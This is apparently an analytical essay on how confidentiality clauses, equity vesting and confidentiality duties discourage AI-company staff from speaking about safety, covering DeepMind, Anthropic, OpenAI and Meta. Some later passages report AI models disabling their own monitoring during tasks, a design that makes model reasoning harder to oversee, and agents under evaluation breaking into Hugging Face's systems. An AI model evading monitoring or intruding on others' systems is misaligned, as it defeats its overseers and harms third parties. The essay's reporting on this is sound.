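A new employee could easily miss a ban on criticism inside a confidentiality agreement, which she would expect to be about secrets. Some employees evidently did miss it. One current employee in Britain told The Washington Post that staff there checked their contracts after Liguori's interview and some found the same clause.

Many had accepted the clause as a condition of being hired, according to 24tv.ua's *Працівники Google кажуть, що їм заборонили розповідати правду про ШІ*. Google therefore has a stronger position under contract law than OpenAI had with its exit release, because DeepMind gave a new employee a job in return for her promises. The clause is also harder to refuse than Anthropic's severance terms, because someone who objected would have had to negotiate over a standard contract or turn down the job, when she knew little about the laboratory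 and had nothing yet to criticise.

Dozens of employees discussed the clause on an internal messaging platform. Some criticised it openly, and others posted an emoji reading "1984", after George Orwell's novel about a state that controls what people may say. The Washington Post reviewed one of the contracts and interviewed two current employees, who stayed anonymous because they feared action by the company. One argued that the public often learns about the harms of AI only from the people who build it, according to NDTV. Kirsch wrote on X that staff were scared to speak about AI safety and military uses because their contracts forbade public criticism (Paul, 2026, *Google faces exodus after AI workers resign over tech giant's military contracts*).

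These accounts come from people who oppose the clause, and a few dozen participants in an online discussion may not represent the whole laboratory. The clause's opponents had different concerns about AI. Liguori and Kirsch were protesting about military contracts, while the employees who spoke to the Post were more worried about AI's effects on society. A ban on all criticism covers both, and could even cover opinions that Google's own leaders are free to express. In September, Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chairman, publicly supported a call to slow AI development, but an employee who said that Google in particular was moving too fast might have breached her contract.

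### What Google changed

On 30 October, a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. On 3 November, a spokesperson said that Google had recently updated its terms for new hires to remove the part of the clause that applied after employment. Google did not say whether it would amend the contracts of existing staff, which the protesters were asking for.

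Suppose the researcher joined DeepMind in London in 2024 and still works there. If she left and criticised Google in reliance on the promise of 30 October, an English court might well stop the company from breaking that promise, under the principle of promissory estoppel. But a company can sometimes recover its rights by giving reasonable notice that it is withdrawing a promise. She would also have to prove what the executive had said in an internal message, which she might not be free to take with her. The newspaper reports would help her, and breaking such a widely reported promise would embarrass Google.

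The change for new hires would not help an employee who signed the earlier terms. A colleague who joined on the new terms could leave after a year and criticise Google without breaching the clause, while she would still be bound by hers after a much longer career. The colleague would still have to wait until he left, because Google removed only the part that applied after employment.

If Google removed the clause from her existing contract, she would no longer depend on a promise. Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026) identifies the difference between promising not to use a term and deleting it as the central issue in the dispute. Google could free her from the ban with a short letter, because it would only be giving up a right of its own. The clause had been public for less than two weeks when Google made its statement of 3 November, so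 the company may not have decided yet. But if it never intends to enforce the clause against people who leave, it gives up nothing by removing it, and a long delay would be hard to explain.

Removing only the lifetime ban would not have let the two anonymous employees speak under their own names, because they would still have been subject to the ban during employment and to their duty of confidentiality, and Google could have dismissed them. Google told LBC, where Paul's report appeared, that it has dedicated channels for raising concerns and strict policies against retaliation. Kirsch had used a formal procedure in September, and by his account it achieved nothing. Google changed its position on former staff only after he and Liguori spoke publicly.

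### Meta's case against Sarah Wynn-Williams

Meta has gone to arbitration to enforce a non-disparagement clause, though against a former employee who did not work on AI safety. Sarah Wynn-Williams was a director of global public policy at Facebook, as Meta was then called, until the company dismissed her in 2017. She signed a severance agreement containing the clause. In March 2025, she published *Careless People*, a memoir that accused Meta's leaders of misconduct and criticised the company's efforts to enter China. Meta disputed her account and took her to arbitration.

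On 12 March, the day after the book came out, an emergency arbitrator, Nicholas Gowen, ordered her to stop promoting it. He also ordered her, as far as she could, to stop its further publication and distribution, make no more disparaging comments about Meta, and retract those she had already made. Gowen found that Meta was likely to win its claim under the non-disparagement clause, but he did not rule on whether the book was true. Meta only had to show that she had promised not to make such allegations, whereas in a defamation case it would have had to contest the truth of each one.

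The order did not bind Wynn-Williams's publisher, which kept selling her memoir, and the book became a bestseller. She testified about Meta before a US Senate subcommittee in April 2025, but she could not give interviews about the book without risking a further breach.

Gowen's interim order was meant to last until arbitrators had heard the full case. It was still in force in September 2025, when the British MP Louise Haigh told the House of Commons that Wynn-Williams faced a $50,000 penalty for each breach and was close to bankruptcy. Meta replied that Wynn-Williams had not had to pay anything, and that the figure came from the agreement she had chosen to sign in 2017. If each interview counted as a separate breach, ten interviews would cost a former employee $500,000, more than six times the $75,000 severance in the earlier example. Returning the severance would therefore not cover the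 penalties.

The Wynn-Williams case is evidence against the common reassurances that old non-disparagement clauses fade in importance and that large companies will not risk the bad publicity of silencing a critic. Meta obtained an order against her within a day of her memoir's publication, almost eight years after she signed the clause, even though its action drew more attention to the book. The case does not mean that AI companies will usually pursue their critics, because a bestselling memoir about named executives gave Meta more reason to act than a researcher's critical blog post would.

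### Comparing the three

| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind, UK | Meta (Wynn-Williams) |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the employee signed | On leaving; in some non-US contracts, on joining | On joining | On leaving, in 2017 |
| What she received | Severance, if she signed on leaving | The job | Severance |
| How long the ban lasts | For good, in the promise Habryka described | For life | Still in force after almost eight years |
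| Secrecy | Some agreements secret until mid-2024 | No known ban on mentioning it | Public since Meta enforced it |
| Enforcement | Promise not to enforce against safety concerns | Promise not to enforce against people who leave | Emergency order in March 2025 |

DeepMind's clause is the hardest of the three to refuse, and it applies even to people who have no dispute with the company. But outsiders now know about it and can take it into account when a former DeepMind researcher says nothing. Before mid-2024, they could not interpret the silence of Anthropic's former staff in the same way, because Anthropic, like OpenAI, had kept its clause secret. The secrecy therefore harmed the public more than the employees who signed, since they knew what they had agreed to.

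The promises not to enforce these clauses also leave different people exposed. McCandlish's promise covers only criticism about safety, so a former Anthropic employee has to decide whether hers qualifies. Google's promise lets former DeepMind employees criticise anything, including military contracts, but leaves current employees no freer than before.

### Whether an unenforceable clause does any harm

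If Google will not enforce its clause and a court might refuse to, the clause's effect may depend mainly on whether employees feel bound by it. One commentator made a similar argument about OpenAI's exit papers in 2024. The commentator wrote that OpenAI would have looked terrible if it had tried to enforce them, so their main effect depended on how restricted the signers felt, and some might not have noticed the clause at all. The events at DeepMind partly support this, since employees who discovered the clause only after Liguori's interview cannot have kept quiet because of it before then.

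But "unenforceable" can mean that a court would refuse to apply a clause, that the company has promised not to use it, or merely that the company seems unlikely to try. Wynn-Williams's case shows how unreliable the last of these is. The law may also void only part of a clause. British law overrides DeepMind's clause only where it would prevent a protected disclosure, which must reveal information about certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger. Liguori's statement that it is wrong to build AI for the military is a moral opinion about contracts that may be entirely lawful, so Google might have been able to enforce the clause against that kind of criticism.

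A clause can also deter someone who would probably win in court. Suppose the researcher has left DeepMind and is considering a critical interview. She thinks there is a 5% chance that Google will sue, and that defending herself would cost £200,000 she could not recover. Her expected cost is £10,000 even if she is certain to win. Because a warning mostly benefits other people, that cost may keep her silent even if the interview would greatly benefit the public.

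On the same figures, if Google's assurance persuaded her that the chance of a lawsuit was only 0.5%, her expected cost would fall to £1,000. If Google deleted the clause, this part of the cost would disappear, though she could still be sued for revealing secrets or for defamation. The figures are invented, but they illustrate why staff can welcome a promise not to enforce the clause and still reasonably ask for more.

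She also has to find out what her contract allows her to say, which may mean paying a lawyer to read it. During the OpenAI controversy, one person proposed publishing a free legal analysis of the exit papers, so that former employees who learned that the clause was weak would be more willing to speak. That could have saved them money and worry, but it would have been less help to those who thought they would win a dispute with their former employer but did not want one.

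One of the anonymous DeepMind employees drew a harsher conclusion, telling the Post, "If it's not enforceable then the reason is to basically intimidate people." This is possible, but companies also keep old terms because nobody has reviewed them, and Google had already dropped the lifetime ban for new hires. Google's motive makes little difference to the deterrent, because employees read the same clause either way.

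In principle, the clause can deter people from speaking, but we cannot tell from the DeepMind protest how many it did. Liguori and Kirsch spoke anyway, but they had both resigned on principle, and people that determined are the least likely to be stopped. Anyone who read the clause and decided to stay quiet would not have appeared in the newspapers. Such a person might also have said nothing without the clause, because she wanted another job in the industry or could not make her point without revealing secrets.

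The strongest reason for keeping some restriction is that employees can be wrong. Spider's Web notes that criticising her company does not make an employee an impartial judge of it. She may misjudge a risk, lack the business context, or simply disagree with a lawful decision. But a ban on all criticism also silences her when she is right, and Google can publicly answer an opinion it thinks is mistaken.

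## How equity discourages criticism without any clause

A DeepMind researcher who publicly criticized Google could still lose a good deal of money even if Google removed its ban on criticism from every contract. The same is true at any AI company that pays its staff partly in shares. If the company dismisses her, she loses her unvested equity. A private company may also exclude her from its next share sale, which would stop her from turning her vested equity into cash. Her criticism may also lower the value of the shares. All of this can happen without a contract term that cancels vested units, like the one in OpenAI's exit papers, and without anyone at the company intending to silence her.

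### What it costs to speak

The hypothetical researcher has $3 million in vested equity and $1.8 million unvested. Suppose she still works at a private AI company and is considering criticising it in a newspaper. She estimates a 30% chance of being dismissed and a 10% chance that the company will never let her sell her shares. She also expects the article to lower the shares' value by 0.1%. Nobody has measured these figures, but they are enough to compare the three risks.

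A 30% chance of losing $1.8 million has an expected cost to her of $540,000, and a 10% chance of never being able to sell $3 million of equity has an expected cost of $300,000. A 0.1% fall in the value of all her equity would cost her $4,800. The total is about $845,000, but it would be different if she had already sold her vested equity, or if she had left the company and still held it.

| | Employed, vested equity unsold | Employed, vested equity sold | Left, vested equity unsold |
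|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal (30%) | $540,000 | $540,000 | $0 |
| No permission to sell (10%) | $300,000 | $0 | $300,000 |
| Fall in value (0.1%) | $4,800 | $1,800 | $3,000 |
| Expected cost | about $845,000 | about $542,000 | $303,000 |

The risk of dismissal makes up 64% of the cost for the employee who has sold nothing, and almost all of it for the employee who has sold her vested equity. For the one who has left the company, nearly all of the cost comes from the company's control over sales. The fall in the equity's value adds little to the cost for any of the three. The equity would have to lose about 11% of its value to cost the employee who has sold nothing as much as the risk of dismissal does.

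The $300,000 is probably too high, because it is based on permanent exclusion from sales. If the company kept her out for only two years, and the delay cost her a fifth of the equity's value, that risk would cost $60,000. The 30% chance of dismissal is just as uncertain. At a company that tolerates public disagreement, she might put it at 5%, which would cut that part of the cost from $540,000 to $90,000. But the calculation leaves out her salary, the new equity she would have received in later years and the difficulty of finding another job in a small industry.

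The balance between the risks also shifts as her equity vests. On her first day she has nothing vested, and a 30% chance of losing the whole grant is an expected loss of $1.44 million. After 36 months, the expected losses from dismissal and from exclusion from sales are $360,000 each. With one month left to vest, they are $30,000 from dismissal and $470,000 from exclusion. Under these assumptions, her total expected loss from criticism falls the longer she stays, and she also knows more by then. But companies often give valued staff further grants, each with its own vesting period, so an employee may never reach a point where little of her equity is unvested.

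One person's criticism rarely moves a company's share price by much, and she would struggle to notice if it did. The fall in value therefore counts for little, even though owning shares is the most obvious reason to want good news about a company. Anthropic's shares touched $115 on their first day of trading and closed 17.1% above the $83 issue price, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*. The drop of about 15% from the day's high to the close would have taken about $740,000 off a $4.8 million holding within hours, compared with $4,800 for the researcher's article.

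Her colleagues may take a different view. KRCU's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (2026) put the company's value at around $1.5 trillion, so a 0.1% fall would be a loss of $1.5 billion. The researcher would bear a tiny part of this, and other shareholders, including her colleagues, would bear the rest. She may therefore face disapproval at work out of proportion to her own loss.

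The calculation also assumes that she already believes the company is reckless and is only deciding whether to say so. Equity may affect her judgment before that point. Someone whose savings depend on a company has a reason to interpret an ambiguous test result favorably, and may sincerely conclude that there is nothing to warn about. The calculation would miss this effect, because she would never consider speaking and so would never weigh the expected cost.

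### How the companies' equity differs

The risk of exclusion from sales is now largely confined to OpenAI, the only one of the five companies compared here that has not listed its shares. In 2024 OpenAI promised to treat current and former staff equally in tender offers, so the 10% in the example is probably too high for most critics. However, OpenAI has not published the contracts for the ordinary equity that replaced its profit units in October 2025, so outsiders cannot check whether it kept its old powers to refuse a transfer or choose who takes part in a sale.

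New staff at OpenAI risk losing less equity if they are dismissed than new staff at a company with a one-year minimum. If the researcher's 4,800 units vested monthly from the start and OpenAI dismissed her after eleven months, she would keep 1,100 of them. Anthropic appears to fall in between. Jacob Coxon, a former researcher, told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that Anthropic staff must stay six months before any equity vests.

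Until recently, Anthropic's staff depended on the company for chances to sell their shares. Its 2025 buyback was open only to current and former staff with at least two years' service, who could each sell up to 20% of their holdings, to a maximum of $2 million, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. On those terms, the researcher could have sold 600 of her 3,000 vested units and would have had to keep the rest until another sale.

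Since the November 2026 listing, former employees no longer need an invitation to sell their shares. The lock-up schedule in the prospectus applied to former employees as well as current ones, as Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* reports, and it tied each release to a fixed date or to the publication of financial results. A former employee who criticises Anthropic may still see the price collapse before she can sell everything. But if the listing removes the risk of exclusion, her expected cost falls from $303,000 to about $3,000.

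After the two early sales that the lock-up allows, most current staff must sell through a preset trading plan, known as a 10b5-1 plan after the American rule that governs it. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* explains that the employee commits in writing to the number of shares, the price and the date. American regulators require at least 30 days between making the plan and selling, and Anthropic requires 60 days for many employees. If the researcher decided on 1 March to sell her shares before criticising the company, she might not be able to sell until the end of April.

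The plans are meant to prevent insider trading and let executives discuss sensitive matters more freely with staff. They could therefore leave employees better informed about the company but slower to end their financial exposure to its share price.

Critics at Google and Meta have the least reason to worry about being able to sell their shares. Listed companies typically let most employees sell during trading windows after earnings reports, according to Mint's *Anthropic may require all employees to follow preset stock sale plans*. A researcher at either company can usually sell her vested shares within a few months and keep the money whatever she says later. Google also earns most of its revenue from advertising, so criticism of DeepMind is unlikely to affect its share price much. She would still lose her unvested shares if she were dismissed.

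xAI is now part of SpaceX, so its staff are in a similar position to Anthropic's. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Weighs Shareholder Sales In Mega-IPO, Breaking From SpaceX*, existing shareholders sold no shares in SpaceX's June 2026 listing. Most could then sell in stages, after earnings reports and on fixed dates, while Elon Musk had to wait 366 days.

Some staff also want to give shares away, and Anthropic matches employees' donations of vested shares to charity with shares of its own. Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* quotes the plan's terms for people whose offer letters came on or after 17 May 2024. For them, the company adds one non-voting share for each share donated. Longer-serving staff get a three-for-one match, according to UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which relays a TechCrunch report. If one of them donated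 shares worth $300,000, the charity would receive $1.2 million in shares. An employee who cares about the charity therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic if she would lose the match when dismissed.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google and Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait before equity starts to vest | None since December 2025 | Six months, according to Coxon | Depends on the grant | Shortened in 2025 |
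| Stock-market listing | None in 2026 | November 2026 | Long established | June 2026, through SpaceX |
| How staff sell | Sales the company arranges | On the market, under a lock-up and then preset plans | On the market, usually in set windows | On the market, under a staged lock-up |
| Donated shares | Terms of the new equity not public | Company matches one for one or three for one | Staff can give away vested shares | Matching terms not public |
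| Largest equity risk for a serving critic | Dismissal, then exclusion from sales | Dismissal | Dismissal | Dismissal |

Outsiders know much less about how the companies use these arrangements. None of the five publishes how much unvested equity its safety staff hold, or how many people forfeited equity when they were dismissed after a dispute over safety. OpenAI and Anthropic have not published lists of the people they left out of past tender offers. Without this information, outsiders cannot replace the 30% and 10% in the example with real figures.

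### Stock options and accounting fraud

The best-known evidence that equity keeps employees quiet comes from research on accounting fraud. In *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016) studied whether companies that misstated their accounts gave ordinary staff more stock options, and whether those options reduced whistleblowing.

The researchers started with shareholder lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2011 that accused companies of financial misreporting. AthensCEO's *New Research from Columbia Business School Explains Why There Are So Few* (2016) reports that the sample contained 784 cases at 663 companies, covering 1,243 company-years of alleged misreporting. The comparison group was every company in a large database of executive pay that had faced no such allegation.

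During the years of alleged misreporting, the accused companies gave rank-and-file staff options over an average of 2.49% of their shares, compared with 1.62% at the other companies. Fortune (2017) reported a narrower gap of 14%, possibly because that figure adjusts for other differences between the two groups. It also reported that the accused companies granted 32% fewer options after the misreporting ended.

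Call and colleagues then compared the accused companies with one another. The companies that a whistleblower exposed had granted options over 1.37% of their shares, while those that avoided whistleblowing had granted 2.44%, or 78% more. The 78% measures the difference in grant size, not any effect of options on employees' likelihood of reporting.

These figures fit the idea that managers granted options to keep employees silent, but they do not prove it. Sloan (2016), in a published discussion of the study, called the evidence intriguing but largely circumstantial, and argued that further research had to rule out other explanations. For example, employees' optimism could explain both the large grants and the silence, because companies may rely more on options when employees think too highly of the company's prospects, and such employees are also less likely to suspect fraud.

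The sums are also surprisingly small. At a company worth $1 billion with 5,000 employees, the difference between 1.37% and 2.44% of the shares is $10.7 million, or about $2,140 of shares per employee. Options on those shares would be worth even less. That seems very unlikely to stop many people from reporting a crime, unless the company gave most of the options to the few who knew about it.

AI researchers' equity is worth far more, so it could affect them more than it affected the employees in the study. But the study concerned wrongdoing that directly raises the share price. When a company overstates its profits, its shares rise, then fall when somebody reveals the truth. A warning about AI may not lower the share price, because if a researcher says her company's models are dangerously capable, some investors may conclude that the models are valuable. The study also measured reports of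 alleged accounting violations, while much of what worries AI safety staff is legal.

Call and colleagues could not examine vesting, which accounts for most of the cost in the researcher's case. Scheetz, Wall and Wilson tested its effect in an experiment with 211 people, reported in *How stock options influence whistleblowing intentions*. They varied whether participants' options would vest soon or much later, and whether the options were worth anything at the current share price. They then measured how willing participants were to report wrongdoing.

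Participants were more willing to report when their options were valuable than when they were worthless if vesting was near, but less willing if vesting was far off. The second situation is closer to that of a new employee at a successful AI company, who has a large, valuable grant and must wait years for most of it to vest.

The first result looks like evidence against the expected-cost argument, since people with valuable options about to vest had the most to lose. Scheetz and colleagues suggest that these participants wanted to stop the fraud before it damaged the company further. They also found a less admirable explanation: many intended to sell first. Half of the employees with options in the experiment said they would sell their stock, if they could, on discovering fraud.

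An AI researcher might also want to sell her shares before speaking, but for a better reason, because she would then no longer lose money if the share price fell. But if she knows something secret that would lower the price, selling first could be insider trading, which American law also prohibits at private companies. The more serious her warning, the riskier it would be to sell before giving it. The experiment is weaker evidence than a study of real reports, because it measured what people said they would do and is described in an unfinished working paper.

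Other experimental evidence complicates the argument about permission to sell. *The Effects of Compensation Structures and Monetary Rewards on Managers' Decisions* (Rose, Brink and Norman, 2018) compared managers paid in restricted stock, which they could not sell freely, with managers paid in unrestricted stock. According to Scheetz and colleagues, the managers with unrestricted stock were less willing to blow the whistle. A manager who cannot sell for years has a reason to want fraud stopped before it ruins the company.

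This finding probably applies to an Anthropic employee waiting for a lock-up to end, since the dates do not depend on what she says. It is less informative about OpenAI, where the company decides when employees can sell. *Restricted Stock is on the Rise* (2021) cites research in which employees of private companies were less likely to blow the whistle than those of public ones. One reason might be that they depend on their employer to let them sell shares, but private companies differ from public ones in many other ways, including how closely regulators watch them.

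### The OpenAI letter of November 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Three days later, staff began signing a letter that threatened to follow him to Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed, and Altman returned within the week.

At the time, investors led by Thrive Capital were preparing to buy staff equity at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, about three times its value earlier that year. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt, and a mass departure to Microsoft would have ended it. Bringing him back was the most likely way to save the sale, which went ahead after his return.

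The letter publicly and harshly criticized the board, not the management that was arranging the sale. If equity influenced the signatories, it encouraged them to speak. The researcher's calculation leads to the same conclusion, because an employee with $3 million of equity to sell would have put the sale at risk by siding with the board and might have saved it by signing.

But the signatories also had other reasons to sign. The board had barely explained itself, many staff were loyal to Altman, and the company seemed about to collapse. Microsoft had offered to hire them at matching pay, which made the threat to leave less risky. Once most of their colleagues had signed, the rest had to consider how it would look if they didn't.

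The number of signatures is a reason to doubt that the sale explains the letter. OpenAI had been hiring quickly, so many signatories had probably joined too recently to have much equity to sell. Comparing staff who had a lot to sell with staff who had nothing to sell would help, but more than nine in ten signed, so the two groups' signing rates could not have differed much. The letter is consistent with the claim that equity affects what staff say in public, but does not prove it.

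### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested. He announced his resignation on X and warned that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post had more than 115 million views by the time Mills published her interview with him. He told her that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

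Coxon's case shows that unvested equity does not stop everyone from resigning. His actual grant is not public, but if it matched the researcher's 4,800 units, he left two months before the first 600, worth $600,000, would have vested. He was one of several researchers who resigned from AI companies in 2026 over safety. Mills notes that others, particularly from Google, left after years of work and presumably after their stock had vested.

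But Coxon lost his Anthropic equity by resigning, so speaking afterwards put no more of it at risk. His case is therefore better evidence of what someone will give up to leave than of what someone will risk to speak while still employed. An employee who wants to stay, perhaps to make the company safer from inside, faces a harder choice.

Coxon also still held equity in OpenAI, his former employer, and depended on the company for any chance to sell it. He warned about the whole industry anyway, perhaps because he trusted OpenAI's promise to treat former staff equally, or because the money mattered less to him than the danger. He did not accuse Anthropic of hidden wrongdoing. He told Mills that he had not seen the company compromise on safety, but feared that competition would make it cut corners later.

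Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, took a risk closer to the one in the researcher's calculation. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he replied publicly that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet. He probably thought his chance of being dismissed for this was small, because Anthropic's own leaders discuss such dangers openly. If he thought the chance was 30%, he was remarkably brave. A junior employee with a complaint about a particular manager or product could not safely assume that Anthropic would be as tolerant.

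### When equity helps people speak

Selling equity can also make criticism easier. The researcher's expected cost falls from $845,000 to $542,000 when she sells her vested equity, and to zero if she then leaves. The cash also makes any remaining loss easier to bear, since an employee with $3 million in the bank can lose $1.8 million of unvested equity and still pay her rent, hire a lawyer and spend a few years without a salary. An employee who hasn't sold any equity may have very little to live on, even if her shares are worth millions.

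On this view, large share sales are good for public debate. OpenAI's have been larger than Anthropic's, according to The Information's reporting in Asianet Newsable, so OpenAI has probably produced more people who can afford to criticise it. The argument's main weakness is timing, because an employee who plans to speak after the next sale stays silent until then, and a warning about a model already in use may come too late to change how the company releases it. Another $100,000 vests each month she waits, so she always has a reason to wait longer.

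Equity can also pay for safety work outside the companies. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its donation matching programme, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. UA.News cites a TechCrunch estimate that employees may have pledged shares worth $23 billion and that the company's contribution could add $53 billion. Much of this is likely to go to AI safety research and to organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. Researchers paid by such organisations don't need to own Anthropic shares, and Anthropic cannot dismiss them.

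If even a small part of that money went to people who test AI models independently, the public might learn more than it would from a few more employees speaking out. But independent researchers would lack the internal evidence that staff see. They might also hesitate to criticise a company whose employees pay for their work, or whose share price determines the size of next year's donations. There is no evidence so far that the pledges have had this effect, and most of the money has not yet arrived.

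### Disclosing who owns what

Because equity can influence what people say in either direction, some people who follow the AI debate have called for commentators to disclose their holdings in AI companies. Journalists already disclose such interests when they quote investors. When KRCU quoted Brad Gerstner, head of Altimeter Capital, praising Anthropic's listing as an investment, it told readers that he was an early investor in the company. A former employee who comments on AI policy may have as large a share of her wealth in one company as he does, and readers often have no way of knowing.

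Coxon's statements to Mills show what disclosure can add. He had given up his Anthropic equity but held equity in OpenAI, a competitor that could in principle benefit from damage to Anthropic. A reader who knew only about the Anthropic equity might think he had no financial interest in the subject. His OpenAI equity does not make his warning less likely to be true, particularly as he directed it at the whole industry, but a reader can now take it into account.

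A useful disclosure names the company and also covers whether the holder can sell her shares now or needs the company's permission, whether the shares have vested, and whether she has pledged them to charity. Unvested equity gives a current employee more reason for caution than vested equity does. The exact value of the shares matters less, and the holder may have good reasons to keep it private, including her own safety.

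Disclosure applies only to people who speak, so it reveals nothing about the researcher who reads her vesting schedule and decides not to write the article. The companies could fill part of this gap by publishing how many employees lost unvested equity through dismissal each year. OpenAI could also publish how many former staff it left out of each sale and why.

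## Confidentiality duties and dismissal for sharing information

Dismissal was the largest downside in the researcher's calculation. A company that tolerates her opinions may still dismiss her for sharing the facts behind them. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote on X that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that the company let him say so. Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted the post in October 2026, after OpenAI fired Korbak and two colleagues over their handling of sensitive information.

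An outsider who reads a post like Korbak's cannot tell whether he has seen an alarming test result or simply disagrees with his managers. Even after their dismissal, Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave few facts about OpenAI's systems. Their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, mentions that Korbak helped look for the cause of a fall in OpenAI's ability to monitor its newest models, but does not say what the cause was. The cause may not have mattered to their argument, but a former employee who knew it would normally have a duty to keep it secret.

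### Weights, a failed test and a skipped test

Saunders distinguishes trade secrets, which would help a rival copy a system, from other confidential information. This distinction is easiest to judge by applying it to what a safety researcher might know about, such as a model's weights, a failed safety test, or a decision to skip a test.

Weights are the numbers, often many billions, that a model learns in training. Anyone who copied them could run the model without paying to train it, and could try to remove its safeguards. They are about as clear a trade secret as an AI company has, and the public would learn almost nothing from them about whether the company behaves responsibly. If the company stored the weights carelessly, its carelessness would be confidential but not a trade secret, because knowing about it would not help anyone build a model. Disclosing it might help somebody steal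 one, though, so a researcher who knew about it would do better to tell a regulator than a newspaper.

OpenAI has disclosed two instances in which its models disabled monitoring systems during tasks, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Suppose a model disabled its own monitoring software in 3 of 100 trials. That number would be no use to a competitor, but if a new design caused the failures, the researcher could not explain them without describing the design. American trade secret law is also broader than Saunders's definition, and can protect knowledge of what failed, because that knowledge saves a rival from an expensive mistake.

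A decision to skip a test contains no technical information. If managers skipped the test to release the model a week earlier, the release date is no longer secret either once the model is out. Saunders would call the decision merely confidential, but OpenAI's 2024 exit papers would still have covered it as one of the company's "practices".

| | Model weights | Failed safety test | Decision to skip a test |
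|---|---|---|---|
| What a competitor gains | The model itself | Little from the result, more from the explanation | Almost nothing |
| What an attacker gains | A copy without safeguards | Perhaps a weakness to exploit | Perhaps a hint of where to look |
| What the public learns | Almost nothing | How the model misbehaves | How the company weighs safety against speed |
| Category under Saunders's definitions | Trade secret | Confidential, though the explanation may be a trade secret | Confidential |

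The distinction works well for the weights and the skipped test, but the explanation of a failed test can be both a trade secret and a safety warning. OpenAI's Astra model is an example. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read this "chain of thought" for signs that a model is about to misbehave. On 1 September 2026, the news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the report "confused". Eight days later, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI whether "opaque recurrence" and "recurrent depth" in Astra would affect its oversight of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own.

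Such a design is a trade secret if a rival could copy it, but it may also be the reason people can no longer supervise the model properly. The same problem arises when AI companies negotiate with outside evaluators. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* cites a person familiar with past dealings, who said disputes and redactions follow when crucial intellectual property is also relevant to a model's risks.

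### How much secrecy a company needs

AI companies have real reasons to keep secrets, including the risk of theft. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* mentions the recent arrest of a Saudi national for allegedly bugging sensitive discussions in OpenAI's meeting rooms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company doesn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive.

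Commercial secrecy can occasionally serve safety too. If a rival learns that a less readable design makes models much stronger, it has a reason to adopt the design. Korbak and colleagues wrote that The Information's article, which was based on a leak, had undermined their own efforts to get companies to limit such designs.

Secrecy also protects frank argument inside the company. A researcher who expects her memo to reach the press will write a less candid one, and her managers may stop inviting her to meetings where she could change their minds. Saunders accepts that employees can abuse openness. In one of his examples, an employee who is invited to write publicly about safety work uses the opportunity to attack her manager. In another, someone submits intellectual property unrelated to any concern through a whistleblower form, hoping it will leak.

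None of this requires a duty that covers every non-public fact. Such a duty lets the company publish its good results while barring staff from disclosing the bad ones. If a model passes seven of ten safety tests and the company announces only those seven, the announcement is true, but a researcher who mentions the other three has breached her agreement. Saunders observes that employees' praise is unconvincing when they can't say anything else in public.

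The need for frank argument is also a better reason to keep a discussion confidential than to keep its outcome confidential. A company could keep secret who argued for skipping a test and still let staff say that it skipped the test. The Right to Warn letter asked for more, including protection for staff who disclose confidential information about a risk after other channels have failed.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

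In April 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI had fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information, following an internal investigation. Both had worked on its superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI systems smarter than themselves. It was not clear at the time what they had allegedly leaked, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*.

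According to The Free Press Journal, Aschenbrenner says he shared a benign brainstorming document with three external researchers. He says OpenAI told him explicitly which action he was fired for. He considers it a pretext and believes OpenAI really fired him for taking concerns about its security to the board. Mowshowitz finds this credible. OpenAI denies that it has ever fired anyone for raising concerns.

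Aschenbrenner accepts that he sent an internal document outside the company, so OpenAI may have had a formal ground for dismissing him. He and OpenAI disagree about whether it would have dismissed someone who had not complained to the board. The best evidence would be how OpenAI treated other people who asked outsiders to comment on drafts, but it has not published that information.

OpenAI's leaders may have had other reasons to want him gone. Silicon described him as an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who reportedly played a key part in the attempt to remove Sam Altman. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* noted that he appeared not to have signed the staff letter demanding Altman's return. This makes it more plausible that the confidentiality breach was a pretext, but doesn't prove it, since a company can also dismiss an opponent for a real breach. A broad confidentiality duty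 makes such a breach easy to find, because almost anyone who discusses their work with outside researchers will eventually mention something non-public.

### The dismissals of October 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI allowed METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, to examine its records of the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that two METR staff and Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt, working as a METR contractor, spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises.

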